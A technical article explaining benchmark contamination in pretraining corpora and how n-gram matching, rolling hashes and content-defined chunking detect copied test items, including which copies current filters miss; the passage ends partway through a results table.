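# Content-defined chunking and n-gram matching for finding copied benchmark items in pretraining corpora

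## What is benchmark contamination, and how does hashing find copied text?

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions, or close equivalents, in the data a language model learned from. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that developers use to score and compare models. MMLU, one of the most common, has thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. A pretraining corpus is the far larger body of text, mostly from the web, that is used to first train a model to predict the next word. Most benchmarks are also public, so some of their questions end up in the corpus, and a model can then answer them from memory.

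Developers search for copied benchmark items by hashing short stretches of text, which turns them into numbers, and checking whether numbers from the benchmark also appear in the corpus. The stretches are usually n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, characters or tokens (the words or word fragments that a model handles as single units). Content-defined chunking, a technique used in backup software, also hashes text, but it cuts the text at points that depend on the local content and then compares whole pieces. Whether chunking could find copies that n-gram matching misses depends on how each method uses its hashes.

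### How test questions reach a corpus

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, lists three ways benchmark items get into training data: through web pages that quote them, public datasets that include the test portion of a benchmark, and synthetic data that another model wrote from benchmark problems.

The web route is the most complicated. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine over 46 terabytes of text and traced a handful of copies to the pages they came from. Some were blog posts and papers that quoted a question as an example. Others were online quizzes that reused questions from a benchmark. Sometimes the questions were online before the benchmark existed. One benchmark's questions, for example, came from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose problems are online. Copies of new benchmarks also spread quickly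 to code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026).

A public dataset can carry a benchmark in bulk. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in a dataset that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 used after pretraining. (The Olmo team has since fixed the error.)

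Measured contamination rates for synthetic data are low. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) checked text that models had produced by rephrasing web pages. In the worst configuration, 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents (0.057%) shared a run of ten units with a test item. But rephrasing breaks up such runs, so this check would not count a reworded test question.

Only a tiny percentage of documents match a benchmark, because almost nothing on the web resembles an exam question. In *K2-Horizon*, the highest rate in any dataset was 0.026% of documents. The share of benchmark items with a copy somewhere in the corpus can still be large. In DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte web corpus, Xu and colleagues found near-complete copies of 27.7% of the MMLU questions they sampled, but none from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026)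 reports matches for under 0.3% of items on nine of twelve benchmarks, but it searched samples of at most a million documents per corpus, so far fewer documents could have contained a copy.

### Why a leaked question can raise a score

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and one with the answer key. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which student reasoned. When benchmark questions are copied into a language model's training data, the answers are often there too. Xu and colleagues found that 82.6% of the copied questions in DCLM-baseline appeared with their answers, in the benchmark's own format.

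How much this helps a model depends on how often the text appears in its training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on corpora with between 0 and 3,162 added copies of MATH, a test set of 5,000 competition problems. Accuracy stayed near that of a clean model up to about ten copies, then jumped to the maximum at around a hundred. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to the clean level, so the models had memorised the text rather than learned mathematics. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, and the benefit grew with model size, so the ten-copy figure may not hold for large models.

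Some recent public models have memorised whole test sets. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave a Chinese model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing past its answer. The model then produced other questions from the same test set, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, this way. With every reproduced item marked wrong, its average over twenty benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models compared. Memorising those items added at most 16.6 points to its average, since the model might have solved some of them unaided.

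In other measurements, the developers of GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4 each compared scores on contaminated and clean questions and concluded that the differences were mostly small (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*). However, if the search used to sort the questions misses copies, the "clean" group also contains leaked questions, which shrinks the gap.

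### Windows, hashes and an index

A school mathematics benchmark might contain the question "A farmer has 17 sheep and sells 9. How many sheep are left?"

Before hashing, a program normalises the text, removing differences in case, punctuation and spacing. The question becomes "a farmer has 17 sheep and sells 9 how many sheep are left", which is thirteen words. Some programs also remove all the spaces, as Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003) do in *Winnowing*, a paper on detecting plagiarism. Benchmarks and documents must be normalised in the same way, as they are in the pipeline that *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes. The developers of the French-English model Gaperon searched for MMLU questions in their raw form and missed some whose formatting on the web differed from the original (*Gaperon*, 2025).

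The program then takes windows of n words. With n = 8, the first window is "a farmer has 17 sheep and sells 9", the next is "farmer has 17 sheep and sells 9 how", and the last is "and sells 9 how many sheep are left". A text of T words has T − n + 1 such windows, here six. The distance between the starts of successive windows is the stride. The six windows come from a stride of 1, which uses every position. With a stride of 8 there would be only one complete window, because the next would start at the ninth word and run off the end. Units can differ, too: Xu and colleagues took windows of 50 characters with a stride of one word. (Plagiarism researchers write k for the length and speak of k-grams.)

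A hash function maps each window to a number of limited size, called a hash. Identical windows always get the same hash, but different windows occasionally do too, which is called a collision. The program stores the six hashes in an index, a table that links each hash to the benchmark item it came from. A hash stored to represent part of a text is called a fingerprint.

To search the corpus, the program normalises each document, hashes its windows, and looks each hash up in the table. A lookup takes about the same time whether the table holds six entries or ten million. If a web page contains the farmer question unchanged and the program checks the window at every position, it finds all six of the question's hashes.

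### The Karp-Rabin rolling hash

Computing each hash from scratch is wasteful because neighbouring windows share all but one of their characters. A text of N characters has nearly N windows of k characters, so hashing them all this way takes about N × k steps. Richard Karp and Michael Rabin published a way to avoid this repeated work in *Efficient Randomized Pattern-Matching Algorithms* (1987).

We can treat each window as a number. If the text is the digit string 4729 and k = 3, the first window is 472. To get the second without rereading the 7 and the 2, we subtract the leading digit's contribution (472 − 400 = 72), multiply by ten (720), and add the new digit (729).

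Letters work the same way once each has a number. Read k characters as the digits of a number in some base b, and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number m:

$$H(c_1 \dots c_k) = (c_1 b^{k-1} + c_2 b^{k-2} + \dots + c_{k-1} b + c_k) \bmod m$$

Moving the window by one position then takes the same three steps:

$$H(c_2 \dots c_{k+1}) = \big( (H(c_1 \dots c_k) - c_1 b^{k-1}) \cdot b + c_{k+1} \big) \bmod m$$

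The remainder keeps the numbers manageable. Without it, fifty characters in base 256 would make a number 400 bits long. Taking remainders at each step instead of only at the end doesn't change the result, because addition, subtraction and multiplication give the same final remainder either way.

Here is the word "sheep" from the farmer question, with a = 1 up to z = 26, k = 3, b = 27 and m = 101:

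| Window | Full number | Hash (remainder after division by 101) |
|---|---|---|
| she | 19 × 729 + 8 × 27 + 5 = 14,072 | 33 |
| hee | 8 × 729 + 5 × 27 + 5 = 5,972 | 13 |
| eep | 5 × 729 + 5 × 27 + 16 = 3,796 | 59 |

In practice, the program never computes the full numbers after the first window. It calculates once that 27² leaves remainder 22. To go from "she" to "hee", it removes the s, which contributes 19 × 22 = 418, or 14 after reduction. That leaves 33 − 14 = 19. It then multiplies this result by 27 and adds 5 for the new e, giving 518, which leaves remainder 13, as in the table.

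For windows of 50 characters, the program would compute 27⁴⁹ once instead of 27². Each update would still take one subtraction, one addition, two multiplications and the reduction. Only the first window takes k steps, so the whole text takes about N steps instead of N × k. The method also works on words or tokens if each one is assigned a number, as each letter is here.

With m = 101, collisions are common. For example, "ran" and "she" both hash to 33. Real systems use far larger moduli. Suppose an index holds a million benchmark hashes and the corpus has ten trillion windows. If hash values spread evenly, 32-bit hashes would produce about 2.3 billion chance matches, and 64-bit hashes about half a match on average. Karp-Rabin values do not spread quite that evenly. Lemire and Kaser (2007), in *Recursive n-gram hashing is pairwise independent, at best*, proved that with an even modulus, including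 the convenient powers of two, some pairs of different n-grams collide more often than they should, even when the program assigns the letters' numbers at random. Because hits are rare, the program can check each one by comparing the actual text.

### Matching windows and cutting text

A rolling hash can do two quite different jobs, and it is easy to confuse them.

In n-gram matching, the program stores a list of benchmark hashes. As the window slides over "sheep", the program looks up the hashes 33, 13 and 59 in that list. Barring a hash collision, a match means that the corpus contains a benchmark n-gram at that position.

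In content-defined chunking, the program at this stage checks each hash against a fixed rule instead of a list. The rule might be "cut after any window whose hash is a multiple of 13". Here it would cut after "shee", since the window "hee" has hash 13, and it would cut after "hee" in every other document. A cut only marks where one chunk ends and the next begins, not whether the text comes from a benchmark. The program then computes a separate hash over each whole chunk and compares those hashes.

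A filter that uses a rolling hash may report a copy when n consecutive words match or when all the text between two cuts matches, so we can't tell how much text must match just from knowing that the filter uses a rolling hash.

### Decontamination and deduplication

Decontamination means searching training data for benchmark items and removing what matches. Deduplication compares a corpus with itself and removes repeats. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how developers now routinely delete identical documents and passages, as well as near-identical documents.

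Deduplication cannot replace decontamination, because it keeps one copy of each text. Whether the farmer question is on 200 web pages or only one, perfect deduplication leaves one copy in the training data. Going from 200 copies to one may well reduce memorisation, given what Schaeffer and colleagues found about copy counts.

The two tasks also differ in scale. A benchmark is small enough that a program can index every n-gram in it, hold the index in memory and check every position in the corpus against it. The 8-byte hashes of ten million n-grams fit into 80 megabytes. Deduplication compares a large corpus with itself, so a full index would be far larger. Four of the *K2-Horizon* models were trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and one 8-byte hash for every position in it would fill 176 terabytes. Schleimer and colleagues had the same problem in 2003 with ordinary document collections,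 where an index of every k-gram would have been much larger than the documents. Deduplication programs therefore have to store fewer hashes, either by keeping only some of the n-gram hashes or by cutting the text into chunks and keeping one hash for each.

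## Does shifting a copy by a few characters hide it from n-gram matching?

A shift hides an unchanged copy only when the program takes its n-gram windows at fixed positions in both the benchmark and the corpus. If it takes windows at every position in at least one of them, it finds every unchanged copy above a certain length, wherever the copy begins.

"Fixed window" can refer to a window's length or its position. Every n-gram filter uses windows of fixed length, each covering n characters or words. A filter can miss a shifted copy only if its windows must also start at fixed positions, such as every fiftieth character, instead of anywhere in the text.

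The farmer question ends with "how many sheep are left", which becomes the 19-character string "howmanysheepareleft" when spaces are removed. A web page might contain the same text with one extra letter in front, perhaps left over from a "Q:" label, giving "qhowmanysheepareleft". This example uses four-character windows.

### Every position in both texts

At stride 1, the original has 16 windows: "howm", "owma", "wman" and so on up to "left". The copy has 17, "qhow" followed by the same 16, so every benchmark window still matches. Extra text in front changes only the positions of the windows, which the lookup ignores, so any unchanged run of n characters is certain to match.

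An extra letter can disrupt matching slightly more when the windows are made of words. If it attaches to the first word and turns "how" into "qhow", the window that begins with that word no longer matches, but the later ones still do.

Several contamination studies compare n-grams from every position in both texts. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) hashes every n-gram in the corpus and the benchmark with a Karp-Rabin hash and looks for hashes that occur in both. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) also slides windows over both texts, using each length from 6 to 13 tokens. In *TMAX* (2026), Ivison, Yin and colleagues compared 13-token windows at stride 1 to check their training tasks for command-line agents against two benchmarks. They found no overlap in their own tasks, while 0.5% of the tasks in another dataset, TerminalTraj, overlapped with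 one of the benchmarks. Because they compared windows at every position, they can't have found zero overlap just because copies were shifted.

### A fixed grid in both texts

A program can store fewer hashes by keeping only every fourth window, which puts the windows on a grid. Here is what that does to the original and to three altered copies:

| Text | Complete windows at stride 4 | Shared with the original |
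|---|---|---|
| howmanysheepareleft | howm, anys, heep, arel | – |
| qhowmanysheepareleft | qhow, many, shee, pare, left | none |
| quizhowmanysheepareleft | quiz, howm, anys, heep, arel | all four |
| howmanyxsheepareleft | howm, anyx, shee, pare, left | howm only |

If n-gram windows start only at multiples of s characters, shifting a copy by d characters hides it unless d is also a multiple of s, because each window in the original starts d characters later in the copy. With s = 4, for example, one extra letter at the front removes every match, while a shift of four letters keeps them all. If all shifts are equally common, about one in s copies will match. Longer windows do not help, because the condition does not depend on n.

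At a stride of 50, the program would miss 98% of shifted copies. The developer could easily overlook this. If a benchmark question is on 200 web pages at random displacements, there is a 98% chance that at least one copy matches, so the developer would probably learn that the question had leaked. But on average only four copies would match, and the other 196 would stay in the training data.

Schleimer and colleagues call selecting every i-th hash "simple but incorrect", because adding one character to the front of a file leaves it with no fingerprints in common with the original. A text that repeats itself can be an exception. In their sample text, "A do run run run, a do run run", the 5-gram "unrun" occurs three times, so a stride of 4 selects it both before and after a one-character shift.

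The last row of the table shows a related effect. An insertion in the middle displaces all the later windows but not the earlier ones. Storage engineers call this the boundary-shift problem. *Benchmarking Content-Defined Chunking Algorithms for Data Deduplication* (Gregoriadis, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) describes it for backup software that cuts files into pieces of equal size. After an insertion or deletion, the software treats unchanged data as new and stores it again.

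### A grid in only one text

Now suppose the program stores only the four grid windows of the original but checks every position in the copy. It looks up "qhow", "howm", "owma" and so on, and finds all four stored windows. The program can also store all 16 windows of the original and look up only the grid windows of the copy. Then "many", "shee", "pare" and "left" all match.

The saving has a price, which is that short copies can fall between the grid windows. A match is certain only if the two texts share an unchanged run of at least

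$$n + s - 1$$

characters (or words, if the windows consist of words). To prove this, number the positions in the gridded text from 0, so that its windows start at 0, s, 2s and so on. Let the shared run start at position p and have length L.

1. Any s positions in a row include exactly one multiple of s. One of the positions from p to p + s − 1 is therefore the start of a grid window. Call it g.
2. That window ends at g + n − 1, which is at most p + n + s − 2.
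3. The run ends at p + L − 1. If L is at least n + s − 1, the run ends at p + n + s − 2 or later, so the whole window lies inside it.
4. The other text contains the same run and therefore the same window. Since the program checks every position there, it finds the window.

The bound cannot be lower. For example, it is seven characters when n = 4 and s = 4. A page that shares only the six characters "owmany" with our original gets no match, because the grid window "howm" starts one character too early and "anys" ends one too late. If the page also shares the next character, giving "owmanys", it matches because it contains all of "anys".

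For 50-character windows at stride 50, a shared run must have 99 characters to guarantee a match. For 13-grams sampled every 10 words, it must have 22 words. With a stride of 1, the program uses every position in both texts, and the run only needs to be as long as one window or n-gram. A smaller stride lowers the threshold but needs more storage. For example, reducing the stride of the 50-character windows to 25 lowers the threshold to 74 characters but doubles the number of hashes.

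Runs shorter than this can still match if they contain a whole grid window. A run of length L, with L at least n, does so in L − n + 1 out of every s alignments. The full farmer question has 59 characters, including spaces and punctuation. With 50-character windows at stride 50, an exact copy of it would match in 10 out of 50 alignments.

All of this relies on one side using every position. (Winnowing, which picks hashes by their value, can give a guarantee even when the program thins out both sides.)

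### rsync and Data Portraits

Andrew Tridgell and Paul Mackerras released rsync in 1996 to update files over a network. It cuts only the old version of a file into blocks of equal length. The computer with the old version sends a short checksum for each block. The computer with the new version slides a window of the same length along its file, one byte at a time, and compares checksums. When it finds an old block, it doesn't need to send those bytes. An insertion at the start of the file shifts all the old blocks, but the sliding window still finds them. A rolling checksum makes checking every byte position fast.

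In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) apply the same idea to training data. They wanted developers to publish a small file that anyone could use to test whether a text was in a corpus. Their program cuts the corpus into 50-character windows at stride 50 and stores the hashes. To test a text, it looks up every 50-character window at stride 1. The paper guarantees a match for any shared run of at least 2n − 1 characters, which is n + s − 1 when the stride s equals the window length n.

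They chose 50 characters because passages of that length are rarely repeated by accident. In a large sample of the Pile, an 825-gibibyte text corpus, only about 1.6% of 50-character windows also occurred elsewhere, compared with 7.5% of 25-character windows and 79% of 10-character windows.

The hashes go into a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. Each stored hash sets a few of the bits to 1, and a lookup checks whether all the bits for a given hash are 1. A stored window therefore always passes, but a window that was never stored can also pass if other windows have set the same bits. In the Pile filter this happens about once in a thousand lookups. The filter takes up 27 gigabytes, around 3% of the size of the corpus. Storing every position would take roughly fifty times as much space, more than the Pile itself.

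At that rate, about one of the 951 windows in a 1,000-character query would match by chance. Marone and Van Durme deal with these false matches by joining matches that are exactly 50 characters apart into a chain, since neighbouring windows from a real copy have that spacing. A chain of two would arise by chance in only about one such query in a thousand. The chain can understate the length of a copy by up to 98 characters, because up to 49 characters at each end can fall outside the matched windows. Marone and Van Durme used this method to find that the Pile contains a complete document from a 2020 English–Inuktitut translation test.

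The 99-character threshold makes the tool better suited to whole documents than to single questions, and its creators recommend it for that use. *StarCoder* (2023), the report on a code-writing model, describes a 26-gigabyte filter of the same kind for checking whether the model's output copies its training data. The report recommends the filter as a first check, partly because it only detects matching strings longer than a minimum length.

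The grid can also be applied to the text being searched for. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of models for studying memorisation, checks its training data for passages before inserting them. For passages of more than 40 tokens, it takes windows half as long as the passage, at a stride of a quarter of its length, and searches for them in an index that finds exact matches anywhere in the corpus. An 80-token passage gives three 40-token windows, and any unchanged run of 59 tokens from it contains at least one of them.

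### How decon samples and extends a match

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used the tool decon to search the training data of its Olmo 3 models. *K2-Horizon* reports using a slightly modified version. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) ran decon on about 62 million web documents and found that 243 overlapped with a benchmark.

According to *Olmo 3* (2025), decon first indexes the n-grams in the benchmark items. It then samples n-grams from each training document and looks them up, so the sampling grid is on the corpus side. This saves time instead of space, since a stride of s cuts lookups by a factor of s. In a demonstration in the tool's guide, Ai2's *Contamination Detection*, decon searched a 30-gigabyte web dataset in under three minutes.

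The guide does not give the stride. The version of *Contamination Detection* that comes with a Python edition of decon uses 5-token windows in its example settings, so with a stride of s tokens, any unchanged run of s + 4 tokens must contain a sampled window. If the stride were 10, for instance, the run would need 14 tokens. The farmer question has 13 words. If each counted as one token, an exact copy would contain a sampled window in nine of the ten possible alignments at that stride.

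A match on a sampled n-gram only starts the comparison:

1. decon lists all the benchmark items that contain the n-gram.
2. It moves left and right from the match through the training document, looking up further n-grams.
3. It drops an item from the list once that item has 11 misses. One replaced token spoils at most five 5-grams, so decon can continue past a small edit.
4. It stops when the list is empty or it reaches the end of the document.
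5. It scores each item by the share of the item's distinct n-grams that it found, and gives rare n-grams more weight.

The stride affects whether decon finds a copy, but not the copy's score once found. An exact copy that decon finds through a single sampled window scores as high as one it finds through several.

A missing answer lowers the score because, by default, the question counts for at most 0.75 of the total when an item has both a question and an answer. A page that copies the question perfectly but omits the answer therefore cannot reach 0.85, the score at which *K2-Horizon* removes a document.

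Decon also makes an exception for "hot" n-grams, which are very common in benchmarks ("which of the following is" might be one). A match on a hot n-gram rarely leads to a real copy, so decon does not start a comparison there. It moves forward one token at a time until it finds an n-gram that is not in the index or a match that is not hot. Inside an exact copy, this usually leads to a distinctive n-gram within a few steps. But if the only sampled window is hot and near the end of the copy, and every n-gram after it in the copy is also hot, decon moves past the copy without comparing it. The n + s − 1 guarantee is therefore not quite strict for decon.

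### Which tools a shift affects

None of these contamination tools uses a grid on both sides, so a shift alone does not hide a long enough copy from any of them:

| Tool or study | Positions used in the benchmark or query | Positions used in the corpus | Unchanged run that is certain to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* | every | every | n tokens |
| Ivison and colleagues | every | every | 13 tokens |
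| Data Portraits | every | every 50th | 99 characters |
| *Hubble*, passages over 40 tokens | every quarter of the passage | every | about three quarters of the passage |
| decon | every | sampled | n + s − 1 tokens, with rare exceptions for hot n-grams |

A shift does affect systems that cut both texts at fixed positions, such as backup software that uses pieces of equal size. A developer could also create this problem by accident, for example by directly comparing two Data Portraits filters to see what two corpora share. Each filter holds windows from a grid, so the comparison would miss about 98% of the shifted copies.

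Content-defined chunking solves the boundary-shift problem for storage systems. The filters in the table do not have that problem, so chunking's resistance to shifts gives it no advantage over them.

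## Which copied test items do today's n-gram filters miss?

An n-gram filter misses a copied question if the copy shares no run of n consecutive words with the original, or if the overlap is too small to reach the filter's threshold. It can therefore miss questions that are short, slightly edited, written in different notation or only partly quoted. A smaller n or a lower threshold would catch more copies, but would also remove documents that share only a stock phrase with a benchmark.

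### A current filter, step by step

N-gram matching dominates current practice because it is simple and scales well, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025). *K2-Horizon*, published in November 2026, describes one such filter in detail. Its developers adapted decon in this way:

1. They prepared 208 benchmarks and split each item into a question, an answer and, in some cases, a passage to read.
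2. They hashed the runs of 8 tokens in the questions and stored the hashes in an index. Decon's default is 5 tokens, but they wanted a match to need a longer overlap.
3. The program found, extended and scored matches in decon's usual way. Short items had to match more closely than long ones.
4. The developers deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher, not just the matching text.

They searched for all 208 benchmarks but deleted matches only for the 18 on which they report results. Anyone who tests the models on another of these benchmarks cannot assume that its questions were removed from the training data.

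The main round of deletions removed 88,625 documents, which contained 197,149 matches because one document can match several items. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, account for 85% of the matches. Some of the documents were probably copies of whole datasets rather than pages that quoted a question. For example, 32 documents produced 565 matches with one set of questions about causal judgement, or about 18 each.

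The filter found no matches for the 2025 AIME or for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The corpus may contain no copies of them, but the filter could also easily miss an AIME problem, because the problems are full of mathematical notation and a page without the answer scores too low to be flagged.

About 87% of the deleted matches scored 0.95 or higher, so they were near-exact copies. This doesn't show that partial copies are rare, because the figure covers only deleted matches, and the filter left anything scoring below 0.85 in the corpus. The developers state that the filter does not find paraphrased or translated items.

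Other developers search less of their data. The *Olmo 3* team concentrated on text from the later stages of training, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end.

### From GPT-3's 13-grams to a range of window lengths

The 13-gram rule goes back to OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. OpenAI lowercased the training text and the benchmarks, removed punctuation and looked for shared runs of words. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* reports that OpenAI measured contamination using runs of 8 to 13 words, depending on the benchmark.

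Developers use n-grams of different lengths to filter out copied test items. Spiesberger and colleagues collected the procedures that developers disclosed for nine model releases and found lengths of 10 to 20 units. DeepSeek-R1 used 10, two Qwen models used 13, and Claude Opus 4.5 used 20 alongside exact and substring matching. GPT-4's developers looked for strings of 50 characters instead. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a method based on meaning, and it does not name the method. For newer releases, developers often don't mention decontamination or refer back to an older report.

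The filter for Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, matched n-grams of two lengths. It marked a training text as contaminated if the text shared any 13-gram with a benchmark, unless that 13-gram was on a list of common phrases. Otherwise, it counted the shared 7-grams and divided by the number of 7-grams in the shorter text. It classed a high ratio as contamination and a moderate one as "partial contamination".

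One of the filter's matches shows that a training problem can contain the answer to a test question even when their wording only partly overlaps. In the test question, the average weight of ten oarsmen rises by 1.8 kg when a new man replaces one who weighs 53 kg, and the question asks for the new man's weight. The training problem has the same setup but gives the new man's weight, 71 kg, which is the test answer, and asks for the number of oarsmen. The two share only 39% of their 7-grams and one long run, from "is increased by 1.8 kg" to "is replaced by a new man", which is 21 words after normalisation.

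### Questions shorter than the window

"What is the capital of Australia?" has six words, so an 8-gram filter cannot find it on its own. The farmer question has thirteen words, which make six 8-grams, one 13-gram and no 20-grams.

A developer can lengthen a short question by joining it to its answer. For multiple-choice benchmarks, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* adds the correct option to the question before searching. This helps only if the answer directly follows the question on the web page. If the page lists four options between them, or puts the answers at the bottom, it does not contain the n-grams that span the question and answer.

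Some filters deliberately ignore short matches. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Its developers automatically confirmed a match between two normalised theorem statements only if the statement had at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. For problems in ordinary language, they required at least 12 content tokens. Two people could easily write the same shorter statement independently, such as "prove that the square root of 2 is irrational". A short formal statement still counted as a copy if it matched the benchmark's byte for byte or was recorded as coming from the benchmark.

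### Edits closer together than n words

An n-gram filter can find an edited copy only if the edit leaves n consecutive words unchanged. Changing "sells" to "loses" in the thirteen-word farmer question leaves no 8-gram unchanged, because "sells" is the seventh word and every run of eight words includes it.

In general, the smallest number of replaced words that can destroy every n-gram in a text of T words is

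$$\left\lfloor \frac{T}{n} \right\rfloor$$

which is T divided by n, rounded down. Replacing every n-th word is enough, since no run of n words can avoid all the replacements. Fewer will not do, because the text contains that many n-grams that do not overlap, and each needs its own replacement. For a 100-word problem, that means 12 replacements with 8-grams, 7 with 13-grams and 5 with 20-grams.

A single replacement, in the right place, can therefore hide any question shorter than 2n words:

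| Length of n-gram | Used for | Longest question that one replacement can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | K2-Horizon | 15 units |
| 10 | DeepSeek-R1 | 19 units |
| 13 | GPT-3, Qwen | 25 units |
| 20 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 units |

(The units are words or tokens, depending on the filter.)

Some programs tolerate mismatches, including decon and Meta's method for Llama 2, which allowed up to four replaced tokens in a matching run. But such programs usually need an exact n-gram to start from. If "loses" replaces "sells" in the farmer question, decon has no exact 8-gram to use. At the default length of 5, it would have four exact n-grams, counting each word as one token. *K2-Horizon* raised the length to 8, which reduced this tolerance somewhat.

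### Markup, notation and tokens

Differences that a reader would hardly notice can prevent n-gram matches, just as edits can. One half can appear as 1/2, as the character ½, or as `\frac{1}{2}` in LaTeX. If a program replaces punctuation with spaces, these become "1 2", "½" and "frac 1 2", so every n-gram that includes the fraction differs.

Punctuation can also cause a mismatch if different programs process the benchmark and the corpus. Phi-4's filter turned "1.8 kg" into "1 8 kg", while a program that deletes punctuation would produce "18 kg". Copies on web pages may have leftover formatting tags between words, or answer options labelled (1) to (4) instead of A to D. Filters that compare tokens can also miss copies because many tokenisers encode a word differently at the start of a line than after a space.

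More thorough normalisation helps catch some of these missed copies. *daVinci-Prover* standardised Unicode characters and mathematical notation. For Lean theorems, it also removed comments and proofs and replaced each theorem's name with a neutral one, so that renaming a theorem would not hide a copy.

It is less clear how much normalisation improves the measurement of contamination. For one trivia benchmark, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* found that two methods without normalisation worked better than two with it. The study suggests that normalisation may have hurt, but could not isolate the cause because the methods also differed in how they extended matches.

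### Split and partial copies

A quiz website may put its questions on one page and the answers on another. If a filter scores each document separately, each page may match too little of the test item to reach the threshold. The same can happen when a reading passage and the questions about it are on different pages.

Developers can also split an item when they cut long documents into pieces for training. If the cut comes after the seventh word of the farmer question, one piece has seven of its words and the other has six, so neither contains an 8-gram from the question. Searching before cutting avoids this. The *daVinci-Prover* developers searched training examples after cutting them into pieces, and when a piece matched, they deleted the whole original example and any copies made from it.

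Filters differ in how much of an item must match. Suppose a page says that the farmer "owns" 17 sheep instead of "has" them. "Has" is the third word, so the edit changes three of the question's six 8-grams and leaves the last ten of the 13 words intact. For PaLM, Google counted a question as contaminated if more than 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the training data. Here only 50% do, so the question would count as clean. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) also uses 8-grams but flags an item if more than half of its tokens match. Counting words as tokens, 10 of 13 match, or 77%, so the question would count as contaminated.

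No threshold suits every benchmark. *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced the DCLM-baseline corpus and searched it for runs of at least ten tokens shared with test items. The paper suggested that a threshold of 20% of an item's tokens might produce many false matches, while 80% might miss some contaminated items.

### Stock phrases that match without copying

N-gram filters also flag items that were not copied, because exam questions share standard wording and programs share standard code. Many Python programs, for example, end with the same two lines, which start the main function when someone runs the file. A benchmark solution can therefore share a long run of tokens with an unrelated program.

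Specialised subjects make this worse. *MiST* (2026) describes training a cybersecurity model on data screened with a 13-gram filter. The filter removed about 3.78% of the candidate training samples, roughly 145 times the highest rate for any dataset in *K2-Horizon*. Most of the removed samples were synthetic texts about entries in MITRE and CVE, public catalogues of attack techniques and software vulnerabilities, and the benchmark questions referred to the same entries. Some of these texts may have given away answers, but a shared identifier does not show that anyone copied a question.

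*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that 27 tasks from the HANDBOOK.md benchmark shared a 13-gram with the training text. The shared runs were stock strings such as field names and timestamps. No task had more than 4.6% of its 8-grams in the training text, so a rule based on the share of matching n-grams would have flagged none of them. When the researchers left those tasks out, training still raised the model's score by 11.0 points.

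A rule based on the share of text that matches can also fail. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) used decon to check a corpus of 159.6 million synthetic documents and flagged any that matched at least 40% of a benchmark passage or 60% of an answer. It inspected 190 matches with SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and all were false. It confirmed only 17 contaminated documents in the whole corpus.

Developers have several ways to reduce such errors:

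- **Allow-lists.** Phi-4's filter exempted 13-grams that were common in Wikipedia and the training data, such as "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii". An allow-list based on frequency alone would be risky, because if enough websites copy a question, its own n-grams become common. Phi-4's 7-gram check could still catch a question whose 13-grams were all exempt.
- **Rarity weights.** In decon's score, a phrase that occurs in hundreds of benchmark items adds little, while "farmer has 17 sheep and" would add much more. Unlike an allow-list, this does not need a sharp line between common and distinctive phrases.
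- **Removing templates.** The pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two models from Nvidia, strips out text that recurs throughout a dataset before comparing anything.

None of these methods can distinguish a distinctive match caused by copying from one caused by a shared source. If a benchmark question and a web page quote the same rare sentence from a novel, they will match even if neither was copied from the other.

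### How the choice of metric changes what counts as contaminated

Developers need a way to compare window lengths and thresholds. There is no list of the questions a model has seen, so *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* uses the model's scores. If a contamination metric identifies leaked questions correctly, the model should do better on them than on the rest. The paper's method, ConTAM, calculates an estimated performance gain (EPG), which is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the questions the metric marks as clean. If a model scores 60% overall and 52% on the clean questions, the EPG is 8 points.

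A difference of 8 points means little if only a few clean questions remain. The researchers therefore divided the gain by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\text{EPG}}{\sigma / \sqrt{N}}$$

N is the number of clean questions, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores on the full benchmark. The threshold chosen for each metric, model and benchmark was the one that gave the highest z.

They compared four metrics on 13 benchmarks and seven models: four Llama 1 models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion. The last column gives the number of model-benchmark pairs, out of 91, for which each metric found a statistically significant gain:

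| What the metric measures | Pairs with a significant gain |
|---|---|
| Share of the question's n-grams that match | 37 |
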